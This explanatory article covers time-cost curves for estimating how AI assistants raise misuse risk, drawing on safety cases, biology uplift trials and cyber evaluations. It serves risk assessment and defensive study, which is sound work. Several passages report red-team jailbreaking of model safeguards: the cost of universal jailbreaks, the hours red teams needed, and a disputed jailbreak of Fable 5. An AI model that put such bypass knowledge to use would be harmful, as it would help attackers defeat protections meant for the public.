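# Time-cost curves: how an attacker's time relates to the probability that a misuse attempt succeeds

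## What a time-cost curve is and where the idea comes from

A time-cost curve is a function p(t) that gives the probability that a misuse attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. A misuse attempt here means a sustained effort, lasting at least a set minimum time, to cause large-scale harm by some stated route.

The idea belongs to the study of risks from AI assistants, the chatbots and coding tools that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Some of these assistants could substantially help a person do serious damage. Developers therefore train them to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, and ban users who keep making such requests. People still get past these safeguards, and the main effect on a determined person may be lost time. An analyst can use a time-cost curve to estimate how much that lost time lowers the probability of harm.

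The curve is cumulative. Its height at ten weeks is the probability of having succeeded at some point during those ten weeks, so it never falls as time passes. It may level off below 1, since some people would fail however long they tried. Estimating harm requires both this curve and a separate willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how long attackers actually persist.

Take an invented example, with an unnamed route to harm and t in weeks of work. None of its numbers comes from data.

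Baseline curve, with no AI assistant: p(t) = 0.2(1 − exp(−t/190))

Unsafeguarded curve, with an assistant that answers everything: p(t) = 0.2(1 − exp(−t/40))

Both curves start at zero and climb towards 0.2, fastest at the beginning. The numbers 190 and 40 are how many weeks each curve takes to get about 63% of the way to 0.2.

| Weeks of work | Baseline | Unsafeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
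| 10 | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| 26 | 2.6% | 9.6% |
| 52 | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| 104 | 8.4% | 18.5% |

At ten weeks, the assistant raises the probability of success from about 1.0% to about 4.4%. We can also compare the curves at the same probability. An attacker without the assistant would need 47.5 weeks to reach 4.4%, so in this example each week of work with the assistant achieves as much as 4.75 weeks without it.

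How much that helps an attacker depends on how long they persist. Someone who quits after two weeks gains less than one percentage point in probability of success from the assistant. Someone who lasts a year and a half gains about ten, and beyond that the gap slowly closes because both curves approach the same ceiling. A third curve, the safeguarded curve, describes the assistant as released and would normally lie between these two. Before release, a developer wants to know where it lies.

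### Hazard, plateau and censoring

Work with time-cost curves often uses the term "hazard", which comes from the statistics of waiting times. Hazard is the rate at which attempts succeed at time t among those that have not yet succeeded. Suppose 100 attempts begin together and 20 of them have succeeded by the end of week 10. If 4 of the remaining 80 succeed in week 11, the hazard for that week is 4 in 80, or 5%, while the cumulative curve rises from 20% to 24%. When the hazard rises over time, the remaining attempts become more likely to succeed in each further week. A falling hazard suggests that most of the attempts that were going to succeed have already done so.

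The plateau is the level, below 1, at which a curve flattens. If sixty of a hundred people solve a hard puzzle within a month, and the other forty would not solve it even in ten years, the curve for this group flattens at 0.6. In the invented example the plateau is 0.2, so four attempts in five would never succeed.

A plateau also makes the hazard fall over time. On the unsafeguarded curve, it falls from 0.5% a week at the start to about 0.16% a week after a year, because capable attackers succeed and leave the pool. Giving both curves the same plateau is a simplification that makes the assistant look less harmful, since it assumes the assistant only speeds up people who would eventually have succeeded without it. A real assistant might also raise the plateau.

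Censoring occurs when a trial ends before a participant succeeds, so that only a lower limit on their time to success is known. Say ten volunteers get eight weeks for a harmless stand-in task, and three finish, in weeks 3, 5 and 7. Those three average five weeks, but reporting that as the typical time would be misleading, because seven of the ten had not finished after eight. The analysis has to include the seven unfinished trials, even though they don't show whether a given volunteer was slow or would never have finished.

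The same thing happens when the unit is money. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search never succeeded on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost there at more than $14,200. That figure is a lower limit for one search method, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million.

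### What the curve is for

The result of a safeguard test is often the number of hours it took to get past the safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of a model's safeguards by having red teams try to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse had grown 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies described a rise of that size, from ten minutes to seven hours, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute's researchers later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

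A 40-fold improvement is a large engineering gain, but it may not prevent much harm. Seven hours is less than a fifth of a 40-hour working week. If an attacker in the invented example has ten weeks, takes seven hours to find a jailbreak, and then has the assistant's full help for the remaining time, their probability of success drops from 4.42% to 4.36%.

Now suppose the developer keeps patching the jailbreaks, and the attacker has to spend half of the ten weeks finding new ones. The probability drops to about 2.4%, even though the first jailbreak might take seven hours in both cases. A novice might also need far longer than an expert red team, or no time at all if someone posts the technique online. The number of hours in the test report therefore doesn't establish how much harm the delay prevents, which is what a release decision depends on. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*,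 a May 2025 post, discusses this gap, including what metric evaluators should use for safeguards and what threshold on it would fit a given level of risk.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Before the release, participants in a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had spent an estimated 1,000 hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities.

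The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. The dispute was over how much the bypass mattered, and the two sides could disagree about this without doubting the 1,000 hours. Anthropic has since written that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Time-cost curves would at least let both sides argue about the same quantity, which is an attacker's probability of success with the jailbreak compared with the probability without it.

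### Effort to breach, 1993

The underlying idea comes from computer security. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected to the rating schemes of the time, such as the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", which graded a system by the protections its designers had put into it. A higher-graded system might well resist attack better, but the grade did not measure resistance, so nobody could be sure that the higher-graded of two systems was more secure in use.

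Reliability engineers describe a machine or program by the probability that it runs for a given time without failing, which they estimate from its behaviour. Littlewood and colleagues applied this approach to security. They replaced failure with breach, and running time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. The security counterpart of the distribution of time to failure would be a distribution of effort to breach. Its cumulative form, F(e), is the probability that a breach takes no more than effort e. This is essentially a time-cost curve with effort on the horizontal axis.

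In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and colleagues already described most of what makes these curves hard to draw. They expected attackers to try their most promising ideas first, which would make the hazard fall as effort increases, but also to learn from failed attempts, which would make it rise. If the two tendencies cancelled out, the hazard would be constant and the distribution exponential. Each curve in the invented example is an exponential distribution scaled down to a ceiling of 0.2. They did not claim to know which tendency is stronger, and called for experiments.

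They also discussed the plateau. If there is some chance that even unlimited effort produces no breach, the distribution is "improper", the statistical term for one whose probabilities add up to less than 1. They thought an attacker could plausibly believe that such a chance exists, and counted this as an argument against the plain exponential.

They also separated the question of how breaches depend on effort from the question of how much effort attackers put in over time, because they considered the first more naturally a property of the system. The later work keeps this separation by treating the time-cost curve and the willingness-to-pay distribution separately.

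The proposal lacked data. Littlewood and colleagues called their work "somewhat tentative" and suggested having "tame" attackers attack a designated system while researchers recorded their effort. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) described two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward.

### The example safety case, 2025

The name "time-cost curve" comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, AISI, the research programme MATS and MIT. The paper does not cite the 1993 paper, so Clymer and colleagues may well have reached the idea independently. Their curve also covers more than a breach in the 1993 sense, which ends when the attacker gets past the system's security. It covers the whole route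 to large-scale harm, and getting past an assistant's safeguards is only one of the steps that take an attacker time.

The curve is used in a safety case, which AISI defined in August 2024 as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular training or deployment context. The person making the argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. The simplest version for an AI system is an argument from inability, such as the one *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out for cyberattacks. Experts describe how the harm could come about, evaluators test the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps, and the results serve as evidence that the model is not capable enough to pose the risk.

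Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical developer whose assistant would give real help to a novice if it answered every request, so the developer has to base its safety argument on safeguards. Its main claim is that, with safeguards in place, the expected harm from the assistant stays below a set threshold. The supporting claims include that the red team is better at evading safeguards than real novices would be, and that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. The developer uses time-cost curves to estimate the amount of harm from the red team's results.

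The calculation, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, combines judgement with test results. Experts on the threat estimate how many attempts occur in a year, how much damage a successful attempt does, how long attackers will persist and what the baseline curve looks like. They use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to estimate the unsafeguarded curve and the rate at which an attacker would make harmful requests. The red team's work yields the evasion cost curve, which shows the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards as a function of the number of harmful requests fulfilled. Adding that time to the unsafeguarded curve, point by point, gives the safeguarded curve. The uplift is the expected harm per year with the safeguarded assistant available minus the expected harm per year without any assistant.

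Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more useful than no model. They say that some of its assumptions are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out any effect on how many people try or how much damage they do if they succeed. They concede that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a handful of answers would be enough to cause great harm, or where the harm could follow within days, because the developer would have little time to notice a failing safeguard and repair it.

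## Defining the attempt, the attacker and the unit of effort

Before gathering data for a time-cost curve, an analyst has to specify the route to harm, the outcome that counts as success, the kind of attacker, and how much work counts as one attempt. If these are vague, the people who supply the numbers will interpret them differently. One expert might estimate how often anyone tries a cyberattack, and another how often professionals succeed at one. Multiplying these estimates would give a number that doesn't describe any real group of attackers, because each estimate is about a different group.

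Clymer and colleagues have experts narrow a broad category, such as cyber offence, to a specific pathway, such as writing a computer virus. A curve for one pathway leaves out attackers who would switch to another, so the safety case must also claim that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way. Where a category contains many pathways, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If people can't get the assistant's help with those, they probably can't get it with the others.

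Success needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described ten runs of Anthropic's model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model finished the attack in three runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Its success rate is 30% if only the whole attack counts, and 69% if every step earns equal credit. The 30% figure suits a time-cost curve better, because an attack that stalls two-thirds of the way through may do little damage. It still covers only part of a real attack, since the simulation starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

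The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example is a "novice", a lone individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. The attacker's skill can greatly change the estimated time. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, modelled how long attackers at four skill levels would need to break into one component of a control system. When the attacker has to wait for a new flaw they can use, the formula gives about 21 days for an expert and 193 days for a novice. The whole difference comes from one expert's judgement that a novice could exploit three of 20 known flaws and an expert attacker could exploit all 20.

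The definition should describe attackers as they are when they start. Someone who starts as a novice and works on a problem for a year may no longer be a novice by the end, but the novice curve should still include the effect of what they learned.

### Where to draw the two-week line

Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume that nobody succeeds in less time. Without a minimum, an evening of idle searching would count as an attempt, so the number of attempts would be huge and the average success rate close to zero.

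Suppose 100 people start on the unnamed route over ten years. Sixty are willing to spend one week on it, 25 would spend three weeks, 10 would spend ten weeks, and 5 would spend a full year. They all have an assistant that answers everything, so the unsafeguarded curve gives each person's probability of success.

| Minimum time for an attempt | Attempts in ten years | Average success rate | Expected successes |
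|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.8% | 1.83 |
| More than 2 weeks | 40 | 3.8% | 1.53 |
| More than 4 weeks | 15 | 7.8% | 1.17 |

Raising the threshold from two weeks to four cuts the number of attempts from 40 to 15 and doubles the average success rate, even though nobody's behavior has changed. The numbers within each row are consistent with each other, but they can't be combined with numbers from other rows. An analyst who multiplied the 100 starts by the 7.8% success rate of the most persistent people would expect 7.8 successes, more than four times the correct figure. An analyst could easily make this mistake if the count came from police records that include brief efforts and the success rate came from experts who were picturing a committed attacker.

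The two-week line also excludes some successes. In this example, the sixty people who stop after a week account for 0.30 of the 1.83 expected successes, so the assumption that nobody succeeds within two weeks is false. Without the assistant, the same sixty people would produce only 0.06 expected successes, so the line leaves out some of the harm that the assistant adds. In general, if an assistant turns a three-week job into a one-week job, successes that would have been counted no longer are. The analyst should use the same line for every curve and set it low enough for the fastest one.

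### Choosing a clock

The invented curves measure time in weeks of work. If a week of work is 40 hours, an attacker who can spare ten hours a week needs 40 calendar weeks to do ten weeks of work. Working hours better measure the attacker's effort, but calendar time matters more to a developer who needs a month to repair a failing safeguard.

Elapsed time can also exceed working time because the attacker is waiting. McQueen and colleagues treat time to compromise as a measure of effort, assuming that the attacker works at a steady rate. But in their model, an attacker with no usable flaw can wait for someone else to announce one, so the novice's 193 days might include very little work.

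Effort can also be measured in money or in queries to a model. A measure in money includes what an attacker buys, such as equipment and other people's labour. Developers can easily count queries, but one answer might save an attacker a month while another saves no time. Clymer and colleagues convert queries into time by assuming that a novice makes a fixed number of useful requests a day.

Littlewood and colleagues thought time alone would rarely be an adequate measure of an attacker's effort. They also counted money, experience, ability and preparation elsewhere. An attacker might study a system off-line or practise on a different one, and timing the attack from first contact with the target would leave out that work. Their clearest counterexample is a bribe, which takes almost no time to offer and whose chance of working depends on its size. If the horizontal axis shows only time, a small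 bribe and a large one fall at the same point on it but have different probabilities of success.

Time does have practical advantages, because researchers can record it in a trial and experts can estimate it. Researchers can also add the hours an attacker loses to safeguards to the hours the attacker spends on everything else. A combined measure of effort would need exchange rates, such as how many dollars are worth a year of training, and Littlewood and colleagues did not supply any.

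Defining a novice as someone with less than $30,000 and almost no experience partly answers their objection, because time is then the main thing left to vary. It is harder to defend the assumption that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If the assistant replaces a consultant the attacker would have paid, the analyst has to convert the money saved into weeks. If it explains a step the attacker would never have worked out alone, no number of weeks can measure that help correctly. Time is a reasonable single measure for a novice with little money on a route that takes months of work, but a much weaker one for a well-funded group, which can pay to avoid slow steps.

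### When an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, using software tools and reacting to the results, without a person directing each step. Suppose an attacker spends two hours instructing an agent and leaves it running for a day. Measured in working hours, this is a two-hour effort. Under the two-week rule, it doesn't count as an attempt, however much computing the agent uses.

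Attempts now take fewer human hours, but someone still has to pay for the computing. Computing is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes.

AISI has published success curves measured in tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used results from ten models on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, where the agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model made five runs at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The researchers recorded the token count at which each run first succeeded, if it did. At each token budget, the curve shows the share of all runs that had succeeded by that point.

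This is built the same way as a time-cost curve, with tokens in place of weeks and a test task in place of large-scale harm. One long run also shows whether the agent would have succeeded on any smaller budget, provided it would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. Runs that used up their tokens without succeeding are censored. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the highest point on each curve reflects the test's limit rather than a plateau.

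In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the post's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

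The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, so a novice with close to $30,000 could pay for nearly 3,000 of them. A spending limit that rules out laboratories and hired specialists may therefore do little to restrict the use of an agent.

The token budget can matter a great deal on a longer task such as The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), no model it tested finished the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no successes. Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

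The curve also moves as models change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs. By the summer, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had finished in one of ten runs, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Tokens can't be reliably converted into an attacker's hours, so the two need separate axes. AISI finds a rough relationship, in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. But individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and the hours are those of skilled people. If an agent does 20 hours of expert work for a novice, it may have saved the novice 20 hours or a year, or done something the novice could never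 have done.

Evaluators who report token counts also need to state how they counted them. Agents repeatedly reread earlier text, which the provider can store, or "cache", so that the model doesn't process it afresh each time. In the sessions Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran for *When Agents Slow Down*, a budget of 100 million tokens, counting cached text, could correspond to only about 3 million without it. Other evaluators measure effort in different units. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) limits agents to 150 or 500 steps, depending on the task, and to two hours. Placing those results on a token curve requires knowing how many tokens the agents used.

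An analyst could handle both kinds of effort by recording human hours and computing cost separately. The simplest way is to treat computing as Clymer and colleagues treat money, by stating a computing budget in the definition of the attacker and drawing one curve in human time for each budget. The minimum effort that counts as an attempt then needs a second condition, so that a large amount of computing qualifies even when the person using it has worked for only two hours.

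### Adding people's hours together

McQueen and colleagues wanted to use an experimental result that teams of two nonprofessional attackers took about four hours on average to break into a system. They couldn't tell whether this meant four hours in total or four hours each, so they chose a total of eight hours, "somewhat arbitrarily". Even if the total had been clear, eight hours of one person's work may not be worth the same as four hours from each of two people.

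The hours do add up if attackers try independently and every hour has the same small chance of success, whoever works it. Call this constant hazard λ, and let the attackers spend times e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ. The probability that none of them has succeeded is then

exp(−λ(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ))

If only total effort counts, then at a hazard of 1% per person-week, one person working for ten weeks has the same 9.5% chance of at least one success as ten people working for one week. Littlewood and colleagues called this approach very naïve because it treats many small attacks as equivalent to a few large ones.

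The plateau in the invented example is enough to make the rule fail. On the unsafeguarded curve, one person who works for 100 weeks has an 18.4% chance of success. If ten people split the 100 weeks equally, and each separately has a one-in-five chance of being someone who could ever succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 36.4%. If the plateau instead reflects a common obstacle, so that either all ten could eventually succeed or none could, the chance stays at 18.4%. The curve for a single attacker is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to choose between the two totals.

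Different people's hours also don't add up when they work separately on a route whose steps must be done in order. If a route has ten steps of one week each, one person can finish it in ten weeks, but ten people who each work alone for a week will each complete only the first step. Their hours would add up if each person handed the work over to the next, but the job would still take ten calendar weeks, and something might be lost at each handover.

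When attackers learn from failure, the order of the hours and who works them also matter. Littlewood and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list and never repeats a failed guess, so each failure improves the odds of the next try. With 1,000 possible passwords, one person who makes 500 guesses has a 50% chance of success. Ten people who each make 50 guesses without comparing notes have about a 40% chance, because they repeat some of one another's guesses. If they share their failed guesses, the chance returns to 50%.

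Shared jailbreaks also undermine Clymer and colleagues' assumption that separate attempts are independent.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much people learn during long efforts. They studied seven programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, in which contestants could keep submitting better solutions. If someone makes repeated independent tries and keeps the best, each doubling of effort should raise their rating by the same amount. The leading contestants instead gained more from later doublings than from earlier ones. For people like these, one day of work by each of ten contestants would be a poor substitute for ten days by one. However, the study included only contestants who finished in the top 50, so it provides little evidence about novices, and selecting people by their final score favours those who improved late.

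AI agents showed the opposite pattern. They improved quickly at first and then slowed, until starting afresh would have used tokens better than continuing. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among different numbers of sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by a margin equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by one equivalent to about 89%. The ten short sessions stopped while the agent was still making good use of its earlier work.

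The best way to split a budget across runs varies by task and model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 65.7% to 72.0%, but three of the six models did worse on difficult mathematics problems when the budget was split. Evaluators who plot success against a total budget, such as 100 million tokens, therefore also need to state how many runs shared it.

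## Estimating the curve with and without an unprotected AI assistant

After defining the attempt, an analyst estimates the baseline and unsafeguarded curves. Past cases offer little help because large-scale attacks by lone novices are rare, and nobody systematically records abandoned attempts or how long people spent on them. That leaves three sources of data: trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the task, expert judgement, and tests of a model's capabilities, with the results converted into a probability of success.

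Only a trial measures what people actually achieve in a given time. But trials are slow, expensive and limited to work that is safe to give volunteers, and the models they use are often out of date by the time the results appear. Experts can assess an entire misuse attempt, even one that lasts years or includes steps nobody could ethically test, but there is rarely a way to check their estimates. Capability tests are cheap, and a developer can run them on every new model before release, but they measure the model's abilities rather than what a novice can do with its help, which is what the curve describes.

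A model can answer expert questions well without helping a novice do laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Researchers ran a trial to test this.

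### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing yet to a measured pair of time-cost curves. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together stood in for the laboratory side of making a virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three of the tasks that formed the core of the procedure.

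An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous conversations. The internet-only group's results therefore give a baseline curve, and the other group's results approximate the curve for an assistant without safeguards, though the models may still have refused some requests.

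Four of the 77 people with models completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues' test gave P = 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

Hong and colleagues also recorded when each success happened and plotted the share of each group that had succeeded by each day, which is a time-cost curve for the stand-in task. The small number of successes limited the usual ways of summarising such a curve. Neither group reached a median time to success, the day by which half the group has succeeded, or came close to it. They report no result for the core workflow from the log-rank test, which compares two curves over their whole length.

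They could calculate the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of days participants went without succeeding, up to a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff at day 53, it was 52.04 days for the people with models and 51.93 for the people without. Anyone who never succeeded counts for the full 53 days. About 94% of participants never succeeded, so the average would have stayed close to 53 however fast the others had been. The near-identical averages are therefore weak evidence about whether the models save time.

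One of the core tasks, growing a batch of cells, was easy enough for the timing to be informative. About 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without. The median time was 31 days with models and 45 days without, the restricted mean time was six days shorter with models, and the log-rank test gave P = 0.012. This is the pattern expected when an assistant shifts the curve to the left. However, this was only one of several tasks, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

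They also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. In a statistical model of this progress, the probability that the AI models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Because there were few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore plausibly lower the chance of success, leave it unchanged, or well over double it. The organisers say in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives them "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems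 about right if "large" means a tripling or more.

### How the forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) predicted the trial's outcome. The respondents expected 12% of the internet group (about nine people) and 27% of the model group (about 21) to complete the core workflow. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group did so.

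The forecasters put both curves too high at eight weeks, and the unsafeguarded curve much too high. They may still have been right about the ratio between the curves. Their forecasts imply that models multiply the chance of success by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

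The invented example shows how easily a trial like this can miss a real effect. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight calendar weeks, which is 156 hours, or 3.9 work weeks of 40 hours. At that point, the probability of success is 0.4% on the invented baseline curve and 1.9% on the unsafeguarded curve, more than four times as high. A trial with groups of 76 and 77 people would produce on average 0.3 successes in one group and 1.4 in the other, with a 17% chance that nobody in either group would succeed. After 52 work weeks, the same groups would produce on average 3.6 and 11.2 successes, and the difference would be much easier to see.

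### What lies beyond the eighth week

We can't tell how the Active Site curves would have continued, because about 94% of the trial's observations are censored. The people with models had got further through the steps, so they might have pulled ahead with more time. But both groups might have stalled at the same obstacle, in which case the curves were already close to their plateaus.

An analyst also cannot simply extend the curves and treat them as curves for an attacker. Active Site made success easier by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and leaving out the work of obtaining materials and setting up. Participants did the tasks as separate exercises and never had to join them into one project. But they had only four hours a day, could not ask anyone for help and were not allowed to study the subject at home. An attacker would face none of these limits. The early part of the curves also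 reflects the timetable, because the organisers released some tasks later than others.

People using the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. That figure could inform the request rate in Clymer and colleagues' calculation, though the trial counted all prompts, useful or not. People who used the models more did not do significantly better, and 40% of the group with model access never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants had received four hours of training in using models, and an attacker who relied on models for a year might become much better at using them.

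### The same generation of models on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, gave a very different impression. Novices solved biology problems at a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without them.

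The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so people with models still got most of the problems wrong.

The obvious explanation for the difference from the laboratory trial is the kind of work involved. Newer models can't explain it, since Zhang and colleagues also used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory bench work. A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory fits this explanation but adds little support. Its results leaned towards the people who had models, but it had only ten participants and the difference was not significant.

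*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the Active Site data and complicates the explanation. One of the core tasks begins with a design choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with getting this choice right. Chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of them went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

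The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original coding. It may be lower, because it is unknown how the people with a bad plan would have done with a good one. But some failures that had looked like poor lab skills were due to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They expect a trial with newer models could show more uplift.

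The best measurement available at the end of 2026 describes models from mid-2025, and there is specific evidence that it would understate the help a novice could get now. This is a serious problem for anyone drawing an unsafeguarded curve. Repeating the trial would take at least several months, and the models would change again in that time. The next trial should copy Zhang and colleagues in having participants write down their best answer at regular intervals. Scoring those answers can show how accuracy grows with each hour of work, even for people who never reach the right answer.

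### From one step to the whole route

An analyst who measures uplift on one step, such as answering design questions, and applies the same factor to the whole curve can misestimate the overall uplift, as the Active Site data show. This table gives the share of each group that completed each core task, the product of those shares, and the share that actually completed all three.

| | Internet only | With models |
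|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Second core task | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Third core task | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| The three rates multiplied | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Completed all three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the rates greatly underestimates how many people finished in both groups. It also puts the people with models ahead by a factor of 1.6, although slightly fewer of them finished. The multiplication treats success on each task as independent, but a careful and persistent person tends to do well on all of them, and nobody in this trial could attempt the third task before succeeding at the first. The analyst needs the probability of completing each step among those who completed the steps before it, which a study of a single step can't provide.

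Improving attackers' success at one step may also barely raise their overall success rate. If 90% of attackers already get through a step, help with that step can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1.11, even if the assistant providing it quadruples scores on a difficult written test.

A large speedup on one step can likewise have a small effect on the whole attempt. Suppose the unnamed route takes 40 weeks of work, including two weeks of design, and an assistant makes the design work four times as fast. This saves the attacker a week and a half, which is like having 41.5 weeks instead of 40. On the invented baseline curve, that raises the probability of success from 3.80% to 3.92%.

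But the whole curve can rise sharply when the assistant helps with a step that stops nearly everyone. If 2% of attackers get past that step without help and 20% do with help, and the other steps stay the same, the curve could rise tenfold. An analyst has to consider every step to tell which case applies. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, so they seem to have thought the laboratory was one obstacle among several.

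### Asking experts about cyberattacks

No trial covers every step of a dangerous route, so some of the numbers have to come from judgement. Expert elicitation collects that judgement in a structured way, so that the analyst can see each person's reasoning and combine the answers. The most detailed application to AI misuse so far is by SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. Its paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

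In each scenario, expected annual harm depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues estimate the probability of success as follows.

The estimate starts with a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. The figures come from incident reports, police and government agencies, and security companies, and mostly date from the few years before attackers widely adopted AI. A specialist reviewed each scenario. Good data are scarce even for this baseline, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

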